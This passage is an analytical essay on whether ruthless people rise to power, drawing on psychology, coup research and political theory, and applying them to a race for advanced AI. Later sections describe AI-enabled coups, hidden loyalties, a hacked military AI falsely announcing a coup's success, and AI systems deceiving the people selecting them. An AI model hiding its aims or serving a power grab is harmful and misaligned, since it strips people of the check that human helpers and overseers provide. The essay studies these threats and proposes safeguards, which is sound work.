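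### Dark traits and how psychologists measure them

Althaus and Baumann describe Machiavellianism as a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends and an obsession with power or wealth. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and need admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's suffering. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, so some researchers combine them into a single score, the Dark Factor.

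Mild versions of dark traits are common. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a 16-item Dark Factor questionnaire, and over a fifth agreed that they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would receive two. The essay *What is malevolence?*, which reports this figure, argues that dark traits vary by degree, so any line between "psychopaths" and everybody else is fairly arbitrary.

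Of these traits, Machiavellianism is largely about a person's methods, while callousness and sadism are about their values, specifically how much other people's welfare matters to them. The correlation between Machiavellianism and the other two is some evidence that ruthless methods go with worse values, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the questions used to measure these traits overlap.

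The usual tests for Machiavellianism and psychopathy are easy to cheat. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* quotes typical items, such as "It is wise to flatter important people" for Machiavellianism and a statement about having broken into a building to steal or vandalise for psychopathy. An executive who wanted to seem decent would know what to answer. Althaus and Baumann add that many studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, whereas the most dangerous people probably have enough self-control to stay out of prison.

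According to *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of workplace research, most studies survey people only once and rely on what they report about themselves. A single survey can't show whether a manager was callous before being promoted or became callous afterwards.

*What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent among adults in general and 12.9 per cent in samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives. Taken at face value, these figures imply that psychopaths are about three times as likely as other people to hold such jobs. But the estimate for the general population falls to 1.2 per cent with one widely used test, so part of the gap may come from differences in how researchers tested each group.

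### The case that malevolent people often gain power

Althaus and Baumann's main evidence is a list of dictators with strong dark traits, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. Althaus and Baumann think such people might also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders in general.

Other research somewhat supports the idea that people with dark traits want power more. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which all four traits were associated with a stronger motivation to attain power. It also cites a survey of candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point Dark Factor scale. That is a large gap, but students and candidates differ in many other ways. If the gap reflects a real difference in character, it is evidence about who runs for office, but it doesn't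 show whether the higher-scoring candidates won.

The list of dictators includes only people who gained power, so it leaves out would-be dictators who were ruined by their own impulsiveness. Psychopathy is also associated with prison, psychiatric admission and homelessness. Althaus and Baumann themselves name rulers who rose within fairly autocratic systems and governed relatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Gorbachev. They also accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly shaped history more than leaders' personalities have, and that political instability may explain both the atrocities and the rise of the people who ordered them.

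### Psychopathy and leadership

Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 independent samples and found that more psychopathic people were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. The link with becoming a leader held for men but was largely absent for women.

Crede told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that executive suites are full of psychopaths. But in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms also stressed that organisations were failing to screen psychopaths out, at least among men.

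Psychopathic people may be better at getting posts than at winning followers. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that Landay and colleagues found psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. Another possible explanation is that psychopathic people exaggerate the positions they have held.

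In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, those who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire reported having held slightly more leadership positions. The correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so psychopathy accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance (boldness), 0.09 for self-centred impulsivity and 0.05 for coldheartedness. Boldness, which many kind people have, seems to matter more than a lack of feeling for others.

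Grijalva, Harms and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that narcissists were more likely than others to become leaders but were no more effective in the role. Narcissists tend to be outgoing, which may partly explain why they become leaders more often.

*Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis, which found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did their jobs less well and behaved more destructively at work. If employers promoted strictly on performance, such people should rise less often than others. But they may compensate by impressing their superiors. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which psychopaths received poor reviews from subordinates but sometimes high appraisals from supervisors.

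### Small correlations at the top of a steep ladder

A correlation of 0.13 makes little difference to who becomes a team leader, but it could matter more for the few people who rise highest. To illustrate, suppose that a dark trait and success in gaining power both follow bell curves, and that the fifth of people with the most of the trait count as ruthless. The table shows the share of ruthless people among those who reach each level.

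| Correlation between the trait and gaining power | Top one in 100 | Top one in 1,000 | Top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 0.05 | 24 per cent | 25 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 0.13 | 31 per cent | 34 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 0.30 | 48 per cent | 57 per cent | 75 per cent |

At a correlation of 0.13, 42 per cent of the one-in-a-million winners would be ruthless, almost the same as the 43 per cent in the earlier raffle example with a threefold advantage. If coldheartedness is the trait that matters, the correlation is 0.05 and the share is only 28 per cent.

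These figures assume that the correlation stays the same all the way up. Nobody has measured whether it does, and it may not. Landay and colleagues found small departures from a straight-line relationship, and the SPSP summary suggests that leaders may be most effective with moderate psychopathy, because recklessness and nastiness eventually frighten people more than they motivate them.

### Selfish people in ordinary careers

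Researchers can only learn whether a nasty character comes before power or after it by measuring people before their careers begin. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) followed two groups of American students who had taken a standard personality test at university. About 14 years later, the researchers asked how much power the former students had at work. Power meant rank, control over subordinates and influence over important decisions.

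Among the 457 people in the first group, a disagreeable personality had almost no association with later power. The standardised coefficient, which is read roughly like a correlation, was 0.045 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). Among the 214 people in the second group, whose co-workers also rated their power, it was 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15). Extraversion did predict power, with coefficients of about 0.25 in both groups.

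This is better evidence than a single survey, but it conflicts with the research on psychopathy less than it seems to. Both intervals include 0.13, the correlation in the large community survey. Anderson and colleagues can rule out a strong advantage for selfish people in ordinary workplaces, but not a weak one that would matter mainly at the very top.

In the second group, co-workers also reported how often each person intimidated others and how much they cared about other people's wellbeing. People who scored higher on either measure had more power. Those who had been disagreeable as students intimidated people more but showed less care. The power they lost by being uncaring (about 0.16) roughly cancelled out the power they gained by intimidating people (about 0.11).

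The same data provide one of the few direct tests of whether people with bad values are more likely to use ruthless methods. A disagreeable personality at university correlated at 0.22 with aggressive behaviour at work 14 years later. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 29 per cent of the most aggressive fifth of workers would also be in the most disagreeable fifth, compared with 20 per cent if there were no link. So aggressive methods are a sign of a selfish character, but most people who use them are not among the most selfish.

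The participants had attended selective universities and averaged about 38 years old when the study ended, so few can have reached the top of a very large organization. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings did not directly address electoral politics, but he expected that disagreeable politicians would also have trouble keeping allies.

### Virtue and influence in the US Senate

*Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (ten Brinke et al., 2015) covers people who had already reached high office, the 151 senators who served between 1989 and 1998. It measures influence by how well a senator recruited colleagues to co-sponsor bills. Senators who displayed virtues such as courage and humanity gained influence when they became committee chairs. Those who displayed vices did not, and those with signs of psychopathy may have lost influence.

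The study judged character on little evidence. *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (University of California, Berkeley, 2016) explains that student assistants coded the first minute of recorded speeches. They treated first-person pronouns as a sign of narcissism and a slight smile or modest dress as a sign of humility, though a skilled manipulator could easily fake the smile.

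If the coding was accurate, the result suggests that decent senators make better use of a committee chair than ruthless ones do. But the study included only people who had already won a Senate seat, so it can't show which kind of person is more likely to become a senator. The researchers also said that Machiavellian methods might work better in other periods.

### What institutions select for

Some institutions select leaders far more strongly than the weak correlations for dark traits suggest. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the records of over 200,000 Swedish candidates to the tests that nearly all Swedish men took for military service, usually at 18. Psychologists had interviewed most of the men and scored their leadership potential, based on social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

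Candidates who failed to win a seat scored slightly above average, elected councillors scored higher, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. Mayors averaged about 0.7 standard deviations above the population for both leadership and intelligence, level with chief executives of firms with 25 to 250 employees. Elected politicians also scored well above their own siblings, so family privilege can't explain most of the difference. The politicians took the tests before their careers began, so holding office can't have raised their scores.

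The Swedish study therefore shows that parties and voters can pick out able people at each stage. But the researchers measured competence, and a calm, energetic liar might have done well in the interview, so the study doesn't show whether the same parties also pick out honest ones.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, measured dishonesty by asking 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. Students were paid more for reporting higher numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether any given roll was misreported, but about a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach less than one time in a hundred.

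Students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses from an earlier experiment, in which Hanna and a colleague had randomly checked attendance. Nurses with above-median totals on the task were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so the task reflected real behaviour. Hanna and Wang found no sign that selecting applicants by ability would make the problem better or worse.

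These results fit the idea that dishonest people seek jobs where they can profit from dishonesty, since Hanna and Wang assume that government jobs offer more chances for corruption than private ones. But the effect is small. The difference was 6.3 per cent, whereas an earlier illustration of self-selection supposed that ruthless people were five times as likely as others to enter a contest. The students were also only stating a preference, and many would never get a government job. Wang told The Harvard Crimson (2013) that the results did not necessarily apply outside India.

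The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that insecure dictators prefer loyal but mediocre ministers, because capable ones are also better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed. This kind of selection removes people who might stand up to the ruler, though it doesn't necessarily favour cruelty.

### Elections, promotion and violent seizure

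Promotion in a company depends on superiors, who may see a more flattering side of someone than subordinates do. Voters know a candidate less well than superiors know an employee, but journalists and opponents have a reason to look for a candidate's past misconduct. Althaus and Baumann think democracies plausibly select more trustworthy leaders than other systems do. They also cite expert ratings in which politicians with autocratic tendencies scored higher on dark traits than the average politician, though the experts may have been biased against them. Many of these higher-scoring politicians had won a majority of votes.

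Violent seizures of power are different because people who refuse to kill or betray anyone are at a serious disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann take this point from the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who argued in 2013 that revolutionary politics selects for ambition, ruthlessness and tolerance of risk. *What is malevolence?* suggests that some environments may select for malevolent people so strongly that their initial rarity hardly matters, and gives the leadership of North Korea as a possible example. The argument is persuasive, but it isn't backed by data like Sweden's, which cover the people who lost as well as those who won.

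Hayek's claim that unscrupulous people rise in totalitarian states fits this pattern better than it fits ordinary careers. He argued that they rise because they will do work that decent people refuse to do, and few offices have much work of that kind. Anderson and colleagues tested whether disagreeable people gained more power in aggressive, harsh and selfish workplaces. The estimates leaned that way in both groups of participants but were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants mostly described fairly mild workplaces, with an average combativeness score of 3 out of 7 in the first group, so the study was a weak test of Hayek's claim.

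The Indian students fit one part of Hayek's mechanism, in which dishonest people are drawn to jobs that reward dishonesty. The Soviet Union fits a stronger version of his theory less well. Khrushchev and Gorbachev rose through the same party as Stalin and broadly shared his ideology but did much less harm, as Althaus and Baumann note. A totalitarian system may therefore favour ruthless leaders more while factions are still fighting for control than once there is an established route to the top.

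### Does power make people worse?

If powerful people behave badly, power itself may be the cause. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015), which Althaus and Baumann cite, tested this experimentally. Participants acting as leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could choose to pay themselves more while reducing the group's total. Leaders with more followers, or with more options to choose from, took more for themselves at the group's expense. Because the researchers decided how much power each leader had, the difference can't be explained by selfish people being more likely to gain power. Honest people behaved better at first, but over time their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

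Anderson and colleagues also suspect that power explains much of the bad behaviour people notice in their bosses, but their own data give this little support. When they retested participants' personalities at the end of the study, those with more power were still no more disagreeable than the rest. Ordinary workplace power may be too limited to change anyone's character, or it may change how people act without changing how they answer a questionnaire.

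The experiment is the more worrying result for a donor, because screening out ruthless people would not prevent this change. But its stakes were small sums of money, so it can't show how large the effect would be in someone who controlled an army or an economy.

### From ordinary careers to a contest for control

Most people who compete to build the strongest AI previously had ordinary careers in companies, universities and investment firms, so research on such careers is fairly direct evidence about them. It suggests that ruthless people are between one and two times as likely as others to reach the top one in a thousand, and that boldness accounts for much of any advantage. An advantage in that range would make the contenders somewhat morally worse than the general population, but many would still be decent people.

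Ruthlessness may help more in this contest than in an ordinary career. In Anderson and colleagues' research, selfish people failed to get ahead because the goodwill they lost cancelled out what they gained by intimidation. If goodwill stopped mattering and intimidation worked as well as before, they would have an advantage of about 0.11. In the bell-curve illustration, that would raise the share of ruthless people among one-in-a-million winners from 20 to 39 per cent. AI could have this effect by replacing human staff, which would leave a leader with fewer people to keep happy.

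A struggle over who commands the AI could be more like a coup than a promotion, especially if the contenders ignored the law. Ruthlessness would then probably help more, as Colgan's argument about revolutions implies. To estimate how much more, historians would have to study failed plotters as well as successful ones.

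## Does needing other people's help hold ruthless contenders back?

Nobody builds advanced AI or takes over a country alone. A contender needs researchers, money, chips and friendly governments, and people prefer to help someone they trust. A good reputation might therefore help a contender more than a willingness to cheat, which would undermine the premise that ruthless methods raise the chance of winning.

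Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country today needs a great many willing helpers, and that this limits how extreme the project can be. But those helpers may not care whether the project is good for anyone else, and they may be wrong about the person they are helping.

### How well helpers would have to judge character

In the earlier raffle example, a fifth of the contenders were ruthless, and each had three times a scrupulous contender's chance of winning. This gave a 43 per cent chance of a ruthless winner. Suppose that nobody can win without helpers, and that helpers back every scrupulous contender but only those ruthless ones who seem decent. If half of the ruthless contenders seem decent, the chance of a ruthless winner falls to 27 per cent. If four in five seem decent, it falls only to 38 per cent. Helpers would have to recognise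 and refuse to back two in every three ruthless contenders to cancel the threefold advantage.

Skilled staff probably have the best chance of holding back a ruthless contender, because they see their leaders every day and often see worse behaviour than the leaders' superiors do. A researcher who stops trusting a chief executive can also take scarce knowledge to a rival. This puts some pressure on leaders to behave decently, at least towards their staff. But a leader can be generous to employees while deceiving regulators, and the employees who leave in protest are those most likely to have objected to the next deception. Their departure slows the contender down but also makes it more ruthless, much as Hayek thought that decent people's refusal to do dirty work opened the way for people willing to do it.

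Customers and investors see less, and mostly judge a company by its products and public statements. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that a product can spread because it is useful or because it only seems useful. Customers do punish failures that hurt them. Microsoft's monopoly gave its browser, Internet Explorer, a large advantage, but people gradually abandoned it once it became known as slow and insecure. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, cite airlines, which compete on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

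Airline passengers insist on safety because they are on the plane, but an AI company's customers lose little if it breaks an agreement with its rivals, and may even get a better product sooner. Investors also have a conflict of interest, since those who expect a share of the winner's gains may prefer whichever contender is most likely to win.

Allied states can supply or withhold chips, electricity and intelligence, but states often choose allies for their usefulness. Britain and the United States fought alongside Stalin because they shared an enemy with him. Helpers also have less influence once the contest is over. In Forethought's report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest sharing decisions about AI through agreements like the one Britain and the United States made in Quebec in 1943, while they were working on the atomic bomb. Each promised not to use the bomb against anyone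 else without the other's consent. In 1946, after the bomb was built and the war was won, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets.

Rivals can also form a coalition against a contender they fear. This could be a powerful check, because the leader may be weaker than all the others combined. But each member would rather let the others bear the burden, and the leader can buy members off. Hadshar expects powerful actors to offer others things they want in exchange for being left alone, and to spread confusion about what is happening. Because coalitions respond to how threatening a contender looks, an openly aggressive contender will provoke one sooner than a patient, deceptive one, and a scrupulous contender with a large lead may provoke one too.

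### Rulers and their winning coalitions

Political scientists have a theory of what leaders do for the people whose support they need. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) call those people the winning coalition. (This is Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, not the co-author of the AI race model discussed earlier.) The coalition's members come from the selectorate, the larger group of everyone with some chance of joining it. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Saddam needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power.

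A leader can reward supporters with private benefits, such as bribes and protection from the law, or with public goods that help everyone, such as schools and secure property rights. The number of supporters the leader needs determines which is cheaper. Suppose a ruler has 100 million pounds, and could spend it on a public health scheme worth 100 pounds to every citizen. If ten generals keep the ruler in power, the ruler could instead bribe each of them with 10 million pounds, which they would prefer to the scheme. But if the ruler depends on ten million voters, they would prefer the scheme, because splitting the money among them would give each only 10 pounds.

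Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a leader who relies on a small coalition and spends on good policy is likely to lose power, because a challenger can win over the key supporters with a better deal. They also conclude that public-spirited leaders are neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy, since even a selfish leader has to provide it when they need millions of supporters. Needing a large coalition therefore mainly affects how leaders behave, rather than who becomes a leader.

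The theory also explains why the supporters of a bad ruler stay loyal. In the mathematical version by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, a challenger can offer the ruler's supporters the entire budget for one period. After that, the challenger chooses a permanent coalition, and a defector's chance of a place in it is W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. If supporters care only about payments, and each year's payment is worth 90 per cent as much to them as the previous year's, their formula implies that the ruler has to pay supporters this share of the budget:

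0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × W/S)

The share falls from 53 per cent when the coalition includes nine in ten members of the selectorate to 10 per cent when it includes one in a thousand, and the ruler keeps the rest. A ruler can keep easily replaced supporters loyal with a smaller share because they have a lot to lose by changing sides.

A leading AI project might depend on a few hundred researchers, a handful of investors, a chip supplier and one government. If the theory extends to companies, that is a small coalition, and a contender could keep its support with shares, contracts and early access while harming everybody else. The contender's need for help would then protect only the helpers. The researchers would still be expensive to keep, as long as few other people could do their work.

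Needing other people's help may also restrain leaders less over time. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that the longer leaders have been in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, although the size of the coalition they depend on matters more.

### Coups and the expectation of success

In a struggle over who commands the AI, people might have to choose sides within hours, as they do in a military coup. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. By his definition, quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, each person has an incentive to do what others are doing, and so chooses according to what they expect others to do. He rejects the idea that the stronger side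 wins, as in a battle, or the more popular one, as in an election.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Danny Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They joined whichever side they expected to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

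Suppose, for illustration, that an officer values being on the winning side at 10 points and being on the side they prefer at 2. The officer will join a coup they dislike if they think its chance of success is above 60 per cent, and one they like if they think it is above 40 per cent. The plotters' character therefore affects the decision only when the officer's estimate is between 40 and 60 per cent. But if the officer valued being on the preferred side at more than 10 points, they would refuse to join a coup they disliked even if it were certain to succeed.

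Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, for example by convincing senior officers that most of the army has already changed sides. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Singh found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have more control over what others hear. Rank and skilful bluffing therefore help a plotter far more than decency does.

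People resisting a power grab can also bluff. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in 1991, they had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who opposed it. According to Orbach, Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that the plotters had no support and that their soldiers were deserting. The plotters lost confidence and called off their attack on parliament.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates shared beliefs. In February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Most soldiers considered him divine, so support collapsed. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power, but even some of their supporters deserted once it was clear that he had survived. Both sides believed that ordinary soldiers would never turn against Hitler while he lived. These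 cases suggest that a strong loyalty can decide a coup when everyone knows that others share it, though in Germany that loyalty protected the more ruthless side.

Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is more encouraging. The plotters took over a television station, a tactic consistent with Singh's analysis, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. A bluff is harder to sustain when people have many independent sources of news.

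### Can people who look ahead select for cooperation?

Staff, customers and officers might get better at choosing whom to help if they thought carefully about the consequences. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about how much difference such foresight makes, although they are writing about competition among AI systems rather than among people.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. Natural selection often favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps an individual spread at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends harm. He therefore expects competing companies and governments to adopt AI agents that deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

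Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from reproducing. Selection by people with foresight produces whatever those people want, and developers mostly want AI systems that do as they are told. Boudry and Friederich add that nuclear power became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous, because natural selection would then be as blind as in the wild.

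Boudry and Friederich make a good case that competition can reward cooperative traits. But they acknowledge that an army might select the most lethal AI, and people also breed dogs to fight. Foresight helps the people selecting an AI get what they want for themselves. It protects others only if those people care about them or have to answer to them, for example through regulation and liability laws, which helped make flying and nuclear power safe.

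An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could also deceive them by hiding its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would want to do this, so the possibility of deception doesn't show that selection would make AI selfish in the first place. That answer is reasonable for AI, but it doesn't help with human contenders, some of whom are selfish before the contest begins and know what staff and investors want to hear.

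### When AI can do the helpers' work

Contenders choose their helpers too, and a ruthless one would want AI that obeys without question. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's coups report that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has historically been a crucial check on power. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, a leader could replace them with personally loyal systems. Hidden loyalties would make this harder to notice, but the check could disappear even if everyone knew whom the systems obeyed.

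In the theory of winning coalitions, this would shrink the coalition, perhaps to a single person, who would not need to win support with bribes or good policy. Even before that, AI would make each human supporter easier to replace. In the formula above, this is like enlarging the selectorate, which reduces what a leader must give supporters to keep them loyal.

A coup by robots would also avoid the coordination problem Singh describes, since robots built to obey one person don't wait to see which side others will join. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so a leader might not need to automate a whole army. AI could also make it easier to bluff the remaining soldiers. In one of their scenarios, a group of officers hacks the AI system that most of the country's military relies on for advice,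 and it tells everyone at once that the officers' coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

Some helpers would probably lose their power to restrain a ruthless contender sooner than others. Researchers could be among the first, because the leading project has a strong incentive to automate AI research during the race. Their threats to resign would then lose force before anyone had won. Replacing soldiers and manual workers takes robots as well as software, so their cooperation may matter for longer. Chip suppliers could keep their bargaining power until the leading project could build its own chip factories.

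Money from AI could also make a government less dependent on its citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that when a revolution threatened, governments that relied on oil, minerals or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without such income tended to expand them and become more democratic. Freedom of assembly and a free press make citizens more productive, but also make it easier for them to organise a revolt, so a government that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to allow either. Davidson and colleagues think taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil. This is an analogy, since no government yet gets most of its revenue from AI.

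After winning, a contender could discard even its allies. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup leader could replace loyal supporters with AI and then do whatever they wanted. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because the economy would no longer depend on the people taking part.

The best argument that distrust holds ruthless contenders back is that nobody could force a winner with a decisive advantage to keep a promise. Investors, allies and senior staff who expect such a winner therefore have a selfish reason to choose someone who would keep promises voluntarily. A ruthless contender's offer of a share in power should be worth little to them. However, this helps decent contenders only if the helpers see the danger while they are still needed and can tell who is sincere. An engineer who sees the contest as ordinary commercial competition will probably choose an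 employer based on salary.

### Keeping the check alive

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several ways to ensure that a leader still has to persuade people. One is for armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no supplier could stage a coup by secretly corrupting its own systems. But if the suppliers all used the same project's AI to design their weapons, that project could corrupt every system, or a single flaw could expose all of the systems to the same hacker. Similarly capable AI systems from different projects could also monitor each other.

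A general could still command large numbers of robots, but only through human officers who each controlled a small group. Alternatively, large operations could require approval from several people, and a court could veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that robots should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any domestic uprising.

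If board members, employees, auditors and legislators from every major party had AI advisers as good as the leader's, those who might resist a takeover would be harder to outmanoeuvre. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI that is good at strategy as widely available as possible, but to restrict military AI to a few government bodies that oversee one another. They accept that a centralised project might reduce racing and be easier to protect from theft, but it would leave the government and army with only one supplier.

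Developers could also train AI to refuse, as a conscientious employee would. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that reliably refused would restore some of the check that human helpers provide. But a developer could also train an obedient model, so outsiders would need some way to confirm which model its leaders were using.

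A leader determined to seize power could try to remove any of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think the safeguards would still prevent many coups, because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because other powerful people would oppose removing safeguards that protect them.

The theory of winning coalitions gives some support to that second reason. It predicts that leaders want supporters who are easy to replace, and that supporters want the opposite. Researchers, officers and officials therefore have a selfish reason to demand these safeguards, as well as a public-spirited one. They will have the most power to do so before AI can do their jobs, because afterwards a threat to resign would do the leader little harm.

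## Do the people who start a decisive project keep control of it?

The founders of an AI project can lose their bargaining power much as its staff can. Governments and investors need the founders while the work is difficult and uncertain, and need them less once it has succeeded. A donor's favoured group could therefore build the strongest AI and still lose the second stage of the contest, over who controls it.

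### How scientists lost command of the atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who started work on the atomic bomb were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped draft, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. The following March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium. They expected it to kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it, but they thought Britain should build one anyway because only a similar bomb could deter Germany.

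The scientists could not build a bomb without a government. The American project cost about two billion dollars, and authority moved to those who could supply the money. In October 1941, Roosevelt restricted policy decisions to himself, the vice-president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff and two science administrators. The army took over construction in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Groves divided up the work so that most people knew only their own part. He distrusted Szilard so much that he drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, but Stimson refused to sign it.

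Eminent scientists did not have much influence either. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready. That September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret, consider using it against Japan, and make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

By the end of 1944, captured papers had shown that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He thought some of his colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because the bomb might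 save American lives, and others because they feared for their careers.

When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Harry Truman, vice-president for less than three months, took command of a project that nobody had properly explained to him. Stimson and Groves briefed him fully on 25 April. On 1 June, a committee under Stimson recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

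Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack in the Franck Report of 11 June. They said such an attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and they proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island before observers from many countries. Four leading physicists advising Stimson's committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

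In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had rejected them. The petition went up through the army's chain of command, Groves held it for about a week, and Truman apparently did not see it before the attack. The army had already ordered the air force, on 25 July, to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready.

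The bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the dead by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Truman did not have to make a separate decision about the second bomb. On 10 August, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval. Groves later described Truman's part in the original decision as noninterference, a choice not to upset existing plans.

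Some of the scientists agreed with the people who took control. In a July poll of 150 of them in Chicago, 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in the most effective way, and 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, which could have meant bombing a city, followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 37 per cent wanted a harmless demonstration first. Defenders of the bombing argue that it ended the war sooner and saved more lives than it took. The case is good evidence that builders can lose control, but much weaker evidence that they lose it to people with worse values.

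### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States, a democracy, built the first atomic bomb and did not use its monopoly to conquer its rivals. In 1946, it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union refused. Some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening it with war to make it accept international control. President Truman did neither, and in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he refused to hand custody of the bombs to the armed forces. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

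The scientists also recovered some influence after the war. Many of them lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. They had more success in this public debate than they'd had trying to change a secret wartime decision.

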